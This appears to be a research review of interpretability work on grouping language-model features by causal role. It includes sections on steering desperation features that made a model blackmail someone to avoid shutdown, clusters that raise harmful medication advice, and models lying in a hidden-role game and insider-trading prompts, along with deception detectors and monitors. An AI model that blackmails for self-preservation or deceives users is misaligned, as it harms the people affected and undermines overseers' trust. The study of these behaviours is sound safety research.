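Turner and colleagues tested an estimate of how much each weight changes the model's output, which they describe as quite similar to TWERA. Removing the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The highest-scoring weights were all helpful, but further down the ranking helpful and harmful weights were mixed. These results support filtering weights by what they do on real text. They only indirectly support ranking downstream features, because the model has one layer and therefore no links from one MLP feature to another.

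### Ranking features that look alike

To see whether the green example was typical, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar top examples and promoted similar tokens, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. It repeated the ranking with the features listed in different orders, so that the right one appeared twice in each position.

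The score is the normalized rank of the right feature,

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

which is 0 if Opus puts it first and 1 if Opus puts it last. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the group. With four candidates, for example, a guesser is equally likely to score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The last column of the table translates each score into an average place in a group of five, where guessing gives 3.

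| Information about each feature | Normalized rank | Equivalent place among five |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

Adding downstream features improved the score by 0.076, about seven times the improvement from adding promoted tokens. But even with all the information, Opus scored less than a third of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking. Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest and the problem "far from solved".

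Ten groups are also too few to establish much. A ranker that gave each group one fixed random order would score 0.355 or better about a tenth of the time. The differences between the rows are somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because all four rows use the same groups. But if the groups count equally, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group shifts the average by 0.1, more than the whole improvement from adding downstream features. The note gives no margins of error, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

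The choice of groups also limits what the comparison can show. The researchers picked features whose ordinary descriptions look alike, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. The small benefit from promoted tokens doesn't contradict Arad and colleagues, who improved steering by selecting features for the tokens they promote. Promoted tokens can't separate the candidates in a group where every feature promotes similar ones. The test gives little evidence about how often an ordinary label would be good enough, but it does match the problem researchers face when they have to choose among several features with the same label.

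In one such case from the note, a feature's downstream connections helped the researchers read its activating text more accurately. Three features looked relevant when the model answered that a sapphire is blue, but only one of them changed the answer when inhibited, to "red". Of the other two, one was a general colour feature, as its top examples already showed. The other's examples seemed to be about blue until the researchers saw that it drove features for red, green and blue values in code. They then noticed that the examples were about the three colours as a group.

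This was possible only because the downstream features were themselves interpretable. A ranked list of downstream features contains only the strongest entries from the output half of a role profile, and someone still has to interpret each one. In this test, Opus judged the candidates from descriptions of their neighbours. It didn't compare their profiles numerically, which is how one would group features by their connections.

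### Why the prediction is weak

Part of the difficulty may be that TWERA describes a feature's usual connections, whereas the test measures its effect on one prompt. Connections measured on the prompt itself seem to predict the effect better. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the attribution graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's estimate of the removed feature's influence on the later one, including indirect routes.

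That figure makes the graphs look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers held attention fixed in both the graphs and the experiments, which makes the direct links almost certain to hold, so the experiments mainly test the indirect ones. The correlation also doesn't account for whether an effect is positive or negative. When the researchers compared their replacement model directly with the original, a disturbance had similar effects one layer later but increasingly different effects in the layers after that. Many layers separate a middle-layer feature from the answer, and its immediate downstream features cover only the first step.

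Work on other components also suggests that connections predict the strength of an effect more readily than its sign. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a statistic based on weights ranked directions by how strongly they were causally tied to a core part of the model, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model family. But the statistic couldn't predict an effect's exact size or sign, which still required an intervention.

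### Features for desperation

Goel and colleagues also tried their method on a safety test. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers amplified several features related to desperation to see whether any would make it blackmail the person.

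Earlier work gave some reason to expect an effect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a "desperate" direction for another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by averaging its activations over stories about desperate characters and subtracting the average over stories about many emotions. According to Anthropic's summary of that work, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs on similar tests, and adding the "desperate" direction raised this rate. A dictionary can contain several features that resemble such a direction, so the new question was which of them had an effect.

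Only one of the candidate features in Haiku 4.5 drove features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others drove features about discussing it. One of those others had similar top examples to the first candidate and promoted similar tokens. The researchers interpret its downstream features as being about describing a willingness to act, and the first candidate's as being about acting on that willingness. Amplifying the first candidate made Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, while amplifying any of the others had no effect.

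This distinction is more useful to someone auditing a model than the one between two kinds of green. A monitor that tracked every feature labelled "desperation" would raise alarms whenever a user talked about a desperate situation, and the same could happen with features labelled "deception". Knowing which feature drives the model's actions would leave the auditor with fewer features to check.

But this is a single success, and the note doesn't report how many candidates there were or how often the amplified model chose blackmail. It also doesn't report whether the researchers settled on their interpretation before they saw the steering results. The difference between describing a willingness to act and acting on it is subtle, so knowing the results could have influenced how they read the lists. As with other steering results, the experiment shows only what the feature can do when amplified,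 which may differ from what it does at ordinary strength.

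## What clusters of features in traced circuits have shown

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret one by one, so researchers group features into supernodes. They first did this by hand, which could take an experienced person about two hours per graph. Several groups have since automated the work, and to do so they had to define what makes two features similar.

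### Supernodes made by hand

In the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to it in different letter cases and contexts, so precise activation labels would distinguish them. But only the word's first letter matters for completing "DAG", and all three promote the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one unit. On this prompt, the three features are close to structurally equivalent in their outputs.

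Another graph shows how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Anyone who sorted the features by activation label would probably leave it out of that group.

Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on what they want to explain, they group features that activate on similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They also prefer the members of a supernode to promote one another, which is typical of a community in a graph, but features can share a causal role without doing so. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction and by the graph's edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. A supernode grouped by hand partly reflects what the researcher already thinks the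 mechanism is, so it needs to be tested.

### Texas and Austin in the capitals circuit

The best-known test is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features, which promote the answer. The model also seems to use shortcuts that bypass the "Texas" features.

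The "Texas" features represent an intermediate result that could lead to many different answers, while the "say Austin" features promote one particular word. Someone sorting features by subject would probably file both under Texas despite this difference.

Lindsey and colleagues tested each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly intact, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

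They also inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The two groups do the same job in their circuits, even though one receives input from "Dallas" and the other from "Oakland". Regular equivalence captures this kind of match, but structural equivalence misses it. Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

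The researchers chose the groups before they measured the effects, which makes the result more convincing. But part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence. They estimate that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

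### Clustering by direction and by co-activation

One can easily automate the grouping without a circuit by clustering either features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions or features that tend to be active on the same text.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) clustered about 16,000 SAE features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B by how often they occurred together. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active within the same 256 tokens, using text from 50,000 documents. Splitting the features into two clusters gave one for code and mathematics and another for English prose. With three clusters, the prose cluster split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for long scientific papers.

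Clusters based on direction agreed with these clusters far more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations on one measure. But with so many features, even a loose match would be highly significant, so this result doesn't show that the two methods produce nearly the same groups.

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin) builds co-activation networks from transcoder features in two small Gemma 3 models and also reports interpretable communities. But features that are active together may do different things. On the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas", "capital", "Texas" and "say Austin" features are all active within a few tokens. Co-activation would tend to group them despite their different roles, and would separate "Texas" from "California".

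*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) presents separate graphs for two kinds of relation between biology features. One connects features that are active in the same sentences or longer passages. The other uses a transcoder to connect features in layer 20 to the features in layer 21 that they appear to support. The first graph largely reproduced the chapter structure of a biology textbook, although the researchers had also used the chapters to choose the features. A chapter on breathing would group features for lungs, blood and oxygen, but we can't tell from a shared chapter which of them drives which.

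A feature's decoder direction is a somewhat better guide to its causal role than co-activation, since the direction limits which later features it can drive. But the direction doesn't show the feature's inputs, and interference can make two directions overlap by accident. Neither method compares features by both their causes and their effects.

### Probe prompting

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) groups features by how they respond to variations of a prompt. The method starts with the most influential features in an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2B. A language model then writes five to ten probe prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content, for example by replacing Texas with California. For each feature, the software records which token it peaks on in each probe and how concentrated its activity is.

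Fixed rules use these records to sort features into groups. A feature that peaks on the same content word, or on several related ones, counts as "semantic". One whose activity spreads over a whole phrase counts as a "relationship" feature. A feature in layer 7 or later that consistently peaks on function words such as "is" counts as "say X", where X is a nearby content word.

Birardi infers the label "say X" from where a feature is active and doesn't measure what the feature promotes, even though the label suggests a causal role. A late feature that suppresses "Austin" just before the word should appear could meet the same conditions. The groups are therefore still based on activation, though on prompts designed for the task.

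Birardi reports two scores for the reduced graphs. Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through the selected features. Completeness is the share of the influence on each node that comes from known features or tokens. The rest comes from the transcoder's reconstruction errors and from features left out. Over five prompts, Replacement averaged 0.54 and Completeness 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs.

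These scores depend on which features one keeps and hardly at all on how one groups them. When Birardi compared probe prompting with two geometric methods on the Michael Jordan prompt, all three used the same 39 nodes and had almost the same Replacement and Completeness. The differences appeared in other measures:

| Measure | Probe prompting | Cosine similarity | Closeness in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
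| Similarity of activation patterns within groups | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Consistency of the peak token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Silhouette score (geometric separation of groups) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

Probe prompting does best on the first two measures, but it had an advantage because Birardi built its groups from the same responses that those measures describe. The layer-based geometric method does best on geometric separation for a similar reason. None of the three measures tests whether the members of a group have the same effect, and Birardi leaves interventions to future work.

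Of the 39 features in the Dallas circuit, 25 responded in a corresponding way on the Oakland prompt. These were in layer 6 on average, while the other 14 were in layer 16 on average and were mostly "say X" features. This fits the idea that the model uses the same early steps for both prompts but needs different features to say different capitals, though the evidence comes from only one pair of prompts.

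Birardi also found almost no correlation (0.02) between how strongly a feature was active and how much influence it had in the graph. If this holds more widely, activation is a poor guide to which features are influential. Probes can still improve labels. Neuronpedia's automatic label for one feature was "AssemblyCulture", while probe prompting produced "(texas) related". The second label fits the feature's strongest example, a Texas government document.

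### Language models as annotators

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph, based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, adding the rest in batches, and then merging or removing groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

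Patel and colleagues tested how well a description of each supernode matched its members, using 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the supernode. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 83 per cent for machine groups of roughly similar size. But GPT-5 mini had formed the machine groups from such descriptions. When the test used activating texts instead, both kinds of group scored 82 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

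The method found a supernode for the unmentioned state or country in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals like the one about Dallas. Setting these supernodes to zero generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. So labels based on activating texts and promoted tokens can recover a real intermediate step, at least when that step is a familiar concept with a name.

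The instructions to GPT-5 mini show what the method can miss. A "hard rule" forbids groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances", including prepositions, sentence completion, capitalization and fragments of words. Such features must stay ungrouped, and a valid group must name a concept. The rule presumably keeps the graphs readable, since features for "of" and "is" turn up almost everywhere. But it also brings meaning-based labels back into a search for mechanisms. Taken literally, it would rule out the "say a word starting with D" features in the acronym graph, which contribute heavily to the answer there. Four of the 15 comparison prompts also depend on grammar, such as whether "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "is" or "are".

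The instructions do forbid GPT-5 mini from combining features that represent a concept with features that promote saying it, and they require it to keep features that suppress tokens separate from both. But its input doesn't include a feature's layer, position in the prompt or edges, so it has to infer these roles from only the feature's text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses.

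Tests on arithmetic showed the weakness of this approach. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had found one pathway that estimates the size of a sum and another that works out its last digit. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions in Gemma, and only 12 of the resulting 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds were named after surface tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign. Gemma may add differently from Claude, so it may not have the same pathways. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87 per cent on the first matching test. Such scores show that a group's members have something in common, but it may have nothing to do with how the model computes the answer.

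Annotation that takes little effort lets researchers look through many more graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another model pick the ten most interesting, and judged two of them worth showing. In one, the traced model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

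### Clustering by causes and effects

The method closest to sorting by causal role comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*. It uses individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, the researchers estimate how much every neuron contributes to the five most likely next tokens and discard those that contribute less than 0.5 per cent. They then describe each remaining neuron with two vectors:

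$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the $i$th input token's vector, and $y_j$ is the logit of the $j$th candidate for the next token. The first vector, the input attribution, estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The second, the output contribution, estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate's logit. To calculate both, the researchers treat the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers on that prompt, which also holds attention patterns fixed.

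Both vectors include influence that passes through other layers and positions, which matters because neurons often depend on distant text. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in the first layer also often affect a prediction several tokens later, which the logit lens can't detect.

The next step is to compare two neurons on each prompt $c$. Let $p_c$ be the cosine similarity of their input attributions and $q_c$ that of their output contributions, with negative values replaced by zero. The overall similarity is the average harmonic mean of the two,

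$$S = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c + q_c}$$

where $C$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons survived the pruning. A term is zero when $p_c$ and $q_c$ are both zero, and $S$ is zero if the neurons never survive on the same prompt.

The harmonic mean is low unless both similarities are high. For the invented "lying" features A and B, which matched on inputs but not on outputs, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, so $S$ is 0. A single cosine similarity gave 0.59 for the same pair. $S$ is also 0 for A and D, which had opposite effects, and almost 1 for A and C.

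Finally, spectral clustering treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to all the others, the method computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,S\,D^{-1/2}$$

with $S$ now standing for the whole table of similarities. The eigenvectors that belong to the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of $L$ give each neuron $k$ coordinates. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into $k$ clusters by their distance in this new space. Arora and colleagues choose $k$ by hand.

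Language models describe the finished clusters, using an extension of the explainer-and-simulator method that OpenAI applied to neurons. Each cluster gets one description of the words that drive it and another of the answers it promotes. Another model shortens the best-scoring pair to a label of one to three words, written as "not[...]" if the cluster suppresses something.

### How close this comes to structural equivalence

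Each entry in these profiles refers to a particular word in a particular prompt or a particular candidate answer, so comparing the profiles tests a graded form of structural equivalence. Unlike full role profiles, they cover only the two ends of the circuit, and the neurons in between count only through the influence they pass on.

This can blur the distinction between successive steps. A neuron that represents Texas and a later one that promotes "Austin" may both depend on "Dallas" and raise the logit of "Austin". Their profiles will then be similar even though one drives the other.

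Like structural equivalence, the method also has trouble grouping neurons that do similar jobs on different words. Neurons that recall Texas and neurons that recall Nevada may never appear in the same circuit, in which case their similarity is zero. Consistent with this, the capitals task produced separate clusters labelled "Dallas Texas", "Las Vegas Nevada" and "Hawaii Hilo", alongside broad ones such as "capital city first token". Regular equivalence might combine the separate clusters into a single group of neurons that recall the state from the city.

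### Comparing the clustering methods

Arora and colleagues compared several ways of clustering the neurons from the capitals task, and the table shows the results for 64 clusters. The first measure is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by the average size, so a lower value means more evenly sized clusters. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other one. The last column gives the share of pairs within a cluster whose output contributions all have opposite signs.

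| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized spectral clustering (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalized | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalized | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

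The harmonic mean makes little difference here. With normalization (the two $D^{-1/2}$ factors in the formula), an ordinary mean does nearly as well, and without normalization the harmonic mean produces more opposite pairs than the ordinary one. Comparing inputs and outputs separately and normalizing the network seem to matter more. Even the chosen method has a silhouette score of only 0.19, so many neurons are almost as similar to another cluster as to their own.

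The comparison also leaves out clusters based on activation labels, decoder directions or co-activation, so it can help choose among versions of role clustering but can't show that role clustering is better than these alternatives.

The researchers tested the descriptions on eight supernodes that people had already made for the Texas circuit. An expert and a language model described each one from the same evidence. For input attributions, their descriptions scored about equally, with average correlations of 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model. For output contributions, the model did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The model could submit the best of 20 attempts, as judged by the same score, so some of its lead may come from having more tries.

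The short labels are less reliable than these averages suggest. Arora and colleagues give many of the capitals clusters in two lists, often under different names. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. The input description of another cluster begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader".

### Removing clusters from the capitals circuit

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent and "Atlanta" to 11.8 per cent. Removing the "capital city first token" cluster made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4 per cent probability. These effects match the cluster labels and resemble what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, but here no one grouped the neurons by hand.

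Removing any of the other 23 clusters tested on this prompt left "Austin" at 87.9 per cent or more. One of them, "not[southern capitals]", suppresses the right answer, and removing it raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent. On a prompt about Georgia, the model tended to answer "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Removing the cluster "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, which fits the cluster's label.

Removing other clusters had effects that their labels would not lead one to expect. On a California prompt, removing "Los Angeles California" left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89.1 per cent, only a few points below its level when unimportant clusters were removed. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent. The researchers interpret this cluster as a general one for capitals, which its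 label doesn't convey.

Arora and colleagues also clustered the neurons that Llama uses for two-digit addition, based on all 10,000 problems. Many clusters track arithmetic properties that Patel and colleagues' method almost never named, such as whether the sum is even or near 42. For 18 + 24, removing one cluster for even sums slightly strengthened the odd answers 41 and 43, but removing or doubling any single cluster left 42 as the top answer. These clusters are some of the best evidence that causes and effects can reveal structure that ordinary labels miss. However, the two projects used different models and units, and Arora and colleagues wrote their descriptions from arithmetic problems alone instead of general text. Restricting the text to arithmetic could account for much of the improvement.

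### Clusters behind harmful medical advice

A more practical test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of it, which produced such advice between 0 and 88.5 per cent of the time. Arora and colleagues traced the circuits for all the variants and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They then set each cluster to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, generated 50 answers each time, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which ones were harmful. Without intervention, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful.

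The correlation in the table is between a cluster's attribution on the variants and how often those variants had produced harmful advice.

| Cluster label | Correlation | Harmful when silenced | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
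| safety refusal trigger | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |
| advice safety refusal | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |

The top two clusters had large effects in the direction their correlations predicted. "Pills safety redirect" has only 13 neurons, and silencing it raised harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent. It also made 21 per cent of answers incoherent, compared with 5 per cent normally, so silencing it did some general damage too. The second cluster responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, and doubling the cluster's activation raised harmful answers to 90 per cent. Someone looking for the cause among features about medicine or safety would probably have overlooked this cluster.

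Other clusters had effects that their labels or correlations did not suggest. Silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers and doubling it raised their rate to 38 per cent, although its name and negative correlation suggested that it protected against harmful advice. "Urgent medication reminders" also had the opposite effect to the one its correlation suggested. Doubling "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. "Advice safety refusal" had the strongest correlation of any cluster, but both silencing and doubling it raised the rate.

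The sign of the correlation correctly predicts whether doubling or silencing a cluster gives more harmful answers for only 11 of the 20 clusters. This is about what chance would give, though some of the differences are too small to mean much with 50 answers each. One reason may be that the profiles describe how neurons affect the first token of the answer, while the judge rated the whole answer. A cluster that promotes a cautious opening could have a different effect a sentence later.

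Doubling a cluster raised the harmful rate in 17 of the 20 cases, almost regardless of the cluster's label. Disturbing this model on this prompt seems to make it less careful in general, and the researchers don't report a comparison with random groups of neurons. The harmful rates of 88 and 90 per cent are too high to dismiss for that reason, but a rise from 28 to 40 or 50 per cent is weak evidence that a cluster has a specific role in giving harmful advice.

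## What labels and roles have shown about deception

A feature can relate to deception in different ways. A topic feature is active when the text is about deception, as in a plot summary of *Othello*. A tracking feature is active while the model itself is deceiving someone, even if nothing in the text mentions it. A producing feature helps cause the deception, so removing it makes a lie less likely.

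A label based on what activates a feature will most likely describe deception as a topic, because ordinary text contains many stories about liars but few cases of the model itself lying. A feature that tracks deception could be useful for monitoring even if removing it had no effect. A feature that represents what the listener already knows could help produce lies, but its label would probably not mention deception because the feature would also be active in honest explanations.

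### Labelled features in a lying game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features labelled "deception" were active while a model lied. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden Fascist leader tries to win an election. The prompt gives the model that role and an invented record of play up to round six, when the other players demand to know which side it is on. It can lie and claim to be a Liberal, or tell the truth and probably lose. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it, and according to the prompt the model's only concern is winning.

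All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six models tested on a version about snails and slugs. But each model played only 2 to 30 times, so lying at least once is weak evidence of how often a model lies. Grok 3 lied in two of ten trials, while several leading models lied every time.

In Gemma 2, SAE features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the expected features, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

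They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, using a steering dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire. They searched it for features related to deception and adjusted more than 100 of them. Llama kept claiming to be a Snail when it was secretly the leader of the Slugs, whether a feature was at its lowest or highest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard could at least control a topic.

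The labels may be wrong. A feature that helps produce the lie might have a label such as "election promises", and a search for "deception" wouldn't find it. Or the dictionary may contain no such feature. Goodfire's public SAE for this model covers a single layer, so it would miss a mechanism in any other layer. The computation could also be spread over many features and survive changes made to them one at a time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested only features that already had a relevant label.

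DeLeeuw and colleagues also got their two negative results from different models, finding inactive features in Gemma but steering features in Llama, so the steered features may or may not have been active during Llama's lies. Bluffing in a game also may not involve the same representations as deceiving a user. The results, which the researchers call preliminary, are a good reason not to rely on a feature's "deception" label to detect deception, but they are weak evidence about whether SAE features in general can reveal it.

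### Comparing honest and dishonest runs

Researchers can also ignore the labels and look for features that differ between honest and dishonest behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading from a model. They sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade, and the SAE activations of the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

However, the features that differed most were labelled by topic: "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". The prompts combined phrases from an earlier study, so those that led to trades may have differed in wording from those that led to refusals, and the clusters may reflect the wording.

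The paper describes sorting a 70-billion-parameter model's answers into groups, but the features of an 8-billion-parameter model also separated the groups. If both analyses used the larger model's answers, the smaller model's features must have reflected something in the text rather than its own decision. The groups also differ in whether the model traded, which isn't the same as whether it lied.

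In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) controlled the wording better by asking models whether simple statements were true and changing only the instruction. One instruction told the model to be honest, another didn't mention honesty, and a third told it to be dishonest and answer incorrectly. With the instruction to be dishonest, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on plain affirmative statements fell from 97 per cent to 10 per cent.

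The average SAE activations for the honest and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Those for the dishonest instruction diverged sharply from both, mostly between layers 10 and 16. A few features were active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other.

These features look like good candidates for tracking deception, but they may simply respond to the topic of dishonesty. Only the third prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", so a topic feature would pass the test equally well. A prompt that mentions dishonesty but asks for the truth would be a useful control. Long and colleagues also didn't intervene on the features, so the study doesn't show that any of them helps produce the false answer.

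If a single feature tracked deception in general, a detector trained on one kind of lie should work on others. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this with classifiers applied to a model's activations. Its measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

A linear classifier applied to a layer two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity. It scored 0.56 when the model concealed that it knew a user's gender. When the model denied having dangerous knowledge, the classifier scored 0.13, which means it usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. But classifiers trained separately for each test, on the model's activations after a follow-up question, scored between 0.82 and 1.

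Each test therefore contained the information needed to tell lies from honest answers, but the classifier hadn't learned a sign of lying that held across all of them. The classifiers for single tests could also have used cues specific to the test, including its topic. Separately, Moustafa and colleagues found that classifiers on Gemma 2 27B did about as well with SAE features as with raw activations. So splitting activations into features doesn't by itself isolate a general signal of deception.

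### A circuit for keeping a secret

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) examined the links between features as well as their labels. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, with ready-made transcoders. Each of their 100 prompts contained instructions to keep a "word" hidden, which was a random string of characters, followed by a user's request for it.

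The study counts any answer that doesn't reveal the word as deceptive. This definition is broad enough to include a reply like "I can't share that", where the model keeps a secret as instructed without misleading anyone.

The researchers chose features in four steps:

1. They made an attribution graph for a prompt.
2. They picked out words in the prompt such as "private" and "hidden".
3. They followed the links from those words to the output, noting features whose labels concerned secrecy, concealment or negation.
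4. They steered the noted features and kept those that changed whether the model revealed the word.

This gave a list of 112 entries, of which 108 are distinct. One feature appears three times, labeled "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Only two of the labels contain the word "deception".

Lim and colleagues then mapped the links among the ten features that appeared in the most prompts, keeping only links present in at least 30 per cent of prompts. The table combines their counts with the number of links each feature could have had, given that features feed only into later layers.

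| Label | Layer | Prompts in which it appeared | Features it feeds | Most it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or concealing | 7 | 63 | 3 | 9 |
| Secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Obscuring information | 23 | 95 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation and inability | 23 | 91 | 0 | 6 |
| Negation | 24 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Hide/hidden | 26 | 78 | 0 | 2 |
| Masking or delays | 26 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Darkness and secrecy | 26 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
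| Data privacy | 29 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Data privacy/secrets | 31 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Among the ten features, those with similar labels differ in role largely because they are in different layers. "Secrets/confidentiality" feeds six of the other nine, while "data privacy/secrets" feeds none because it is in the latest layer, with none of the others after it. "Hiding or concealing" and "hide/hidden" also differ mainly because one comes 19 layers before the other.

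The more informative pair is "obscuring information" and "negation and inability". Both are in layer 23 and appeared in more than 90 prompts, but "obscuring information" feeds all six later features and "negation and inability" feeds none. Their labels differ, though, so even this pair doesn't show that features with the same label can have different roles. The table also counts only links among the ten features, which the researchers chose by label, so "negation and inability" may still strongly affect other features or the output directly.

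Steering the ten features down together made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had hidden it. Steering them up made it hide the word on 21 per cent of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had hidden it. This last effect is hard to explain if the features simply promote concealment.

The strength of the intervention may be the cause. The researchers tested only one strength, adding or subtracting five times a feature's normal activation, which takes it to six times or minus four times its usual value.

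They then steered only the "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" features, and compared the result with steering each of the 28 pairs of the other eight features. Steering the chosen pair down revealed the hidden word 100 per cent of the time, against an average of 45.8 per cent for the other pairs. Steering it up produced concealment 17.3 per cent of the time, against 3.7 per cent.

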